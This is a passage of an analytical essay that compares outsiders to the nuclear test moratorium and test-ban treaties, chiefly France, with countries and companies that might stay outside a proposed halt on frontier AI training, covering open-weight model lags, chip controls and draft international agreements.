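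Politics had also changed. The Berlin Wall had made the German question somewhat less urgent, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Harriman came to suspect that Khrushchev wanted as many signatures as possible in order to isolate China. In Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, talks of getting "all 130 countries" to join so that poorer countries, particularly in Africa, would put pressure on Beijing. Harriman thought the theory was still too uncertain to act on. If it was right, a Chinese test gave the Soviet Union a reason to stay in the treaty, because leaving would have ended China's isolation.

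France was isolated too. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, it was the only Western country that had not signed, and West Germany's signature annoyed de Gaulle most. In 1966, a few months before France's first Pacific test, he announced that the country would leave NATO's integrated command. After that, it was harder to argue that France was testing on behalf of the alliance.

The treaty's survival shows that tests by a country outside an agreement need not end a halt in testing, even when they are large and continue for years. It also counts against the idea that the Soviet Union could not tolerate French testing in 1961. Unlike the moratorium, the treaty was formal and allowed underground tests. Its parties had also just finished large test series, and relations between them had improved. Because these changes came at the same time, comparing the treaty with the moratorium cannot show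 how much each one mattered.

The treaty did little to restrain France directly. France moved its tests underground in 1975, after lawsuits and protests from its Pacific neighbours, but by then it had hydrogen bombs and a suitable site. According to Burrows and colleagues, an underground test in 1978 cost about half as much as one in the atmosphere.

### A treaty that outsiders can block

The 1963 treaty took effect as soon as its three original parties had ratified it, nine weeks after they signed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, but cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. These states had taken part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. They include the five established nuclear powers as well as India, Pakistan, Israel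 and North Korea.

Britain, China and Russia insisted on a strict rule because they did not want to be bound while countries close to having a bomb remained free to test. The rule would have met the Soviet complaint of 1961, since no party would have to stop testing while a capable outsider continued. But it also let any of the 44 named countries keep the treaty from taking effect. India objected to being named and blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

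The established nuclear powers also tried to protect their programmes. France and Britain wanted to keep the right to conduct safety tests in exceptional circumstances, and China wanted explosions for mining and construction, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The United States proposed an "easy exit" from the treaty but later dropped the idea. The final text repeats the "extraordinary events" formula of 1963. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton said that he might invoke it if his advisers could no longer vouch for a weapon essential to the American deterrent (the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* reproduces part of the statement). On this reading, a fault in a country's own warheads could justify leaving, even if no other country had tested.

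### How France came to join

President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992. His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced in June 1995 that France would resume with up to eight underground tests in Polynesia, to complete a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. The tests set off riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French goods abroad. France carried out six between September 1995 and January 1996, and Chirac then ended testing permanently. France signed the new treaty in September 1996 and ratified it in April 1998, on the same day as Britain.

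France joined the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without getting the disarmament it had demanded from the other powers. The United States and Russia had made deep cuts by 1996, but both still had far more weapons than France. By then France expected to maintain its arsenal with simulations. Its record suggests that its technical needs decided when it would stop testing, although the end of the Cold War and the protests must also have mattered.

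The United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing in response to the French series, or to Chinese tests that continued until July 1996. Nor did any of the five established powers openly resume after the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, or after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017. This restraint rested on national promises and a treaty that was not in force, and it covered underground tests too. A halt can therefore outlast tests by outsiders without a treaty in force or the freedom to test underground, the two features that seem to have helped most in 1963. All five powers had long test records by then, which again suggests that it matters how much the participants still have to learn from testing. But they had also signed the 1996 treaty and were being monitored by a worldwide network, so the later cases do not separate this cause from others either.

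### The halt since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty. President Vladimir Putin wanted to put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did, much as the Soviet Union had promised in 1959. Its withdrawal left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing. Of those nine states, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed the treaty, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not.

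On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries because of their programmes. The United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denied. *Nuclear Testing*, an April 2026 collection of treaty texts from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, still listed the 1996 treaty as not in force.

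The accused states say they are observing the halt, and very small underground explosions are hard to distinguish from other tremors. The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but these cannot begin until it enters into force. The rule meant to keep capable states from staying outside the treaty has therefore also prevented inspections in the states that joined it.

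## Countries and companies outside a halt on AI development

The argument over France may recur in a dispute about artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no government has told its companies to stop training more advanced AI models. But some of the people who build these models want a pause, and much of the argument is about which countries and companies would stay outside it. Developers train a model by running enormous calculations on specialised chips to set its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A halt would mainly limit training and let people keep using existing models.

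Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued for a global slowdown in an essay on 12 September 2026. At about the same time, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments. Experts assess these in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Amodei also wanted the US government to stop China from getting the best AI chips and the machines that make them. That would include stopping smugglers and preventing Chinese developers from using chips in other countries over the internet, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's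 AI development*.

On 6 December Amodei opposed an American pause that did not include China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)). He also wanted other countries to be able to verify the pause (Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026)). Two days later Beijing called for global regulation to keep AI safe, which was well short of agreeing to stop (Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Says Supports Global Framework to Ensure AI Safety* (2026)).

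The three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958 without France, which had not yet exploded a bomb. Amodei would not have the United States pause AI development without China, and his caution is understandable because Chinese developers are already close behind the American leaders. But China could refuse to stop, as France did. Under a pause combined with chip restrictions, it would have to stop while it was behind and would be less able to catch up afterwards.

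The moratorium is one of the case studies in CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), an American study of what makes cooperation between adversaries succeed or fail. The case study concerns relations between Washington and Moscow. Proposals for an AI halt draw more on later treaties, so the parallels with France are inferences from the history, not claims made in the proposals.

### How quickly an outsider could catch up

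France exploded its first atomic bomb more than fourteen years after the United States did, and its first hydrogen bomb almost sixteen years after the first American one. It worked on nuclear weapons throughout the 34-month moratorium and still had none it could rely on when the moratorium ended.

AI developers follow one another much more closely. The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer published the parameters on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

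Other researchers have measured the gap in different ways. The research group Epoch AI averages it over 2026 using its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* considers only computer-security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 sets of tests, separates the sets with public data from those with private data.

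| Source | Basis | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Common index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

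The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so the American lead is probably longer than three months. But even a ten-month lead is less than a third as long as the moratorium.

If the leading American developers had stopped on 3 December and Chinese developers had kept up their recent pace, the best Chinese open-weight model would match the best public American one in early March 2027. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers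 AI much smarter than people a threat to human survival. They thought a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

These estimates assume that outsiders would keep their pace after the leaders stopped, but they might slow down. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract capabilities is to train a new model on a stronger model's answers. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers could catch up quickly, but they would then have no better American models to copy and would need to do more of their own research to go further.

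### Foreign models in participating countries

In 1961 Khrushchev accused France of sharing its nuclear test results with the other Western powers, though surviving records make this unlikely. If a developer outside a halt on AI development released open-weight models, its results would reach the participants without any secret arrangement. A company in a country that had stopped training could download a better foreign model on the day it was released.

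American companies already use Chinese models in this way. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, have used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee found that such models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The committee chairmen compare them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small rural phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. The chairmen expect that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions.

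If the United States stopped training and China did not, American firms would have a growing reason to switch to Chinese models, and American developers would lose customers. The government would face pressure to end the halt or to ban Chinese models too. A ban would be politically and technically difficult. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

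Open-weight models might help a halt survive because both sides can download them, whereas the French test data in Khrushchev's common pool would have helped only the Western side. If the United States and China had both stopped, and a laboratory in a third country published a better model, neither could easily complain that only the other had benefited. But the country with more chips could still make more use of the model, and the halt would have failed to keep the new capability from spreading.

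### Blaming a rival's ally

The Soviet Union counted French tests as Western tests when it wanted to resume its own. The equivalent for AI would be the United States or China abandoning a joint halt because of a laboratory in a country allied with the other. Nobody can observe this before a halt exists, but the two countries are already arguing about technology alliances.

Late in 2026 the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, a group concerned with technology supply chains, signed a declaration on coordinating their policies on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily objected to it in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Chinese officials could cite such a declaration to argue that a laboratory in any of the ten countries was working for the American side. Khrushchev used an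 agreement on training French forces in a similar way.

An accusation that a country was using an ally to evade a halt would be more plausible than it was in 1961. De Gaulle was very unlikely to run an American weapons programme, but an American company could move its training to an allied country during a halt. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their draft agreement would make each of the three governments responsible for preventing its part of the forbidden research.

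The Soviet leaders would probably have resumed testing even without the French tests as an excuse. Similarly, a laboratory that kept developing AI in a country allied with a participant might do little on its own to end a halt, but it would give an excuse to a government that already wanted to leave.

### When every country is outside

France was the only country testing during the moratorium, and African governments imposed some diplomatic penalties on it. A country that refused to join an AI halt would not stand out in the same way at first, because every country is still free to train AI models. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". The House Homeland Security Committee considers China's free distribution of models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them.

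Smaller countries are training models too. According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A government that wanted to keep training during a halt could present its model as a similar public project, which would be harder to condemn than France's bomb.

Khrushchev predicted that other countries would follow France's example. Many countries are already developing AI. The moratorium only had to keep three governments from resuming an activity that much of the world feared, whereas an AI halt would have to turn people against an activity that many governments encourage and hundreds of millions of people benefit from. Opinion may be moving that way. Scher and colleagues mention a statement from late 2025, not binding on any government, in which tens of thousands of people called for prohibiting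 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

### What draft agreements would do about outsiders

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues covers in much more detail how to treat countries that do not join.

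Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and each have a veto. Members would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspectors.

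The main incentive to join would be access to chips. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in a member country, but the coalition could withdraw that access. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

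Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its disputed status complicates formal membership. Under the draft, Taiwan would declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The agreement would encourage but not require members to watch for dangerous AI work in countries outside it. If they found any, they could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or attack the data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

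The Geneva draft treaty would have limited French testing only by barring Britain and the United States from helping. Scher and colleagues consider a similar rule too weak for a halt on AI development because they think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

They also make it much harder for a member to leave and blame an outsider. A member could withdraw over "extraordinary events", as under the 1963 treaty, but would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence.

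These rules would be credible against a small country with a few large data centres, but much less so against a nuclear-armed state that made its own chips. That is a strong reason to include China in the coalition from the beginning. It is hard to imagine either leading power handing over its chips after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions. One remedy they suggest is a switch that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. They wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

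### Whether one outsider makes a pause futile

A common objection to a pause is that a single outsider can defeat it. If the danger comes from the first very powerful system, it makes little difference whether a cautious country or a reckless one builds it, and a pause might let the reckless one get there first. The objection is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear tests, because French explosions added to the world's fallout but did not cancel the benefit of the other three powers' decision to stop testing.

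Scher and colleagues agree that a halt must eventually cover every country, but argue that the participants could also stop outsiders, because advanced AI depends on chips that very few companies can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three firms dominate the special memory they require. France, by contrast, made its own plutonium. Scher and colleagues also expect that the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country into joining.

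This reply is weaker if China stays outside, since it already makes some notable AI chips. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an outsider would need only about an eightieth as much after four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but this restriction could not be enforced directly in a country that had not joined.

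Another reply is that a pause can be useful even if it does not last. A few months might be enough to finish particular safety tests or negotiate with the outsiders. The leaders would lose some or all of their advantage, which is why Amodei wants China included, but they could resume before anyone overtook them. The objection is therefore more convincing against a long halt by one country than against a short pause with a definite purpose.

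### Where the comparison with France fails

Other countries could detect France's atmospheric tests from far away. A training run gives off no such signal, but Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips from its size, heat and electricity supply. They are unsure about a centre with 1,000 chips, and think that one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

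Finding a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Underground nuclear tests posed a similar problem because they were hard to tell from earthquakes. Suspicion of outsiders that were doing nothing wrong could therefore harm an AI halt, as could outsiders that were openly training.

An outsider could also be a company. If a few American developers agreed to stop, any rival that had not signed would be free to continue, as France was free to test during the moratorium. If the American government ordered the halt, it could compel the rival to stop, a power it did not have over France. A halt required by law would therefore leave fewer outsiders than a voluntary one, although companies might try to move abroad.

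AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. A nuclear test produces knowledge, but engineers must still build each bomb, and France needed about four more years after its first explosion to put a weapon into service. A training run produces the model itself. Once its developer publishes the parameters, other people can copy them at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably recall them. Scher and colleagues accept that stopping people from using models already released would not be feasible, so they would forbid only large amounts of further training on them. An outsider that published a powerful model before joining the halt would still have changed what everyone else could do.

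The three nuclear powers also had time to wait and see what France would do, because its bombs were few and small and it would need years to threaten their lead. Participants in an AI halt might have only months before an outsider caught up, so they would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.
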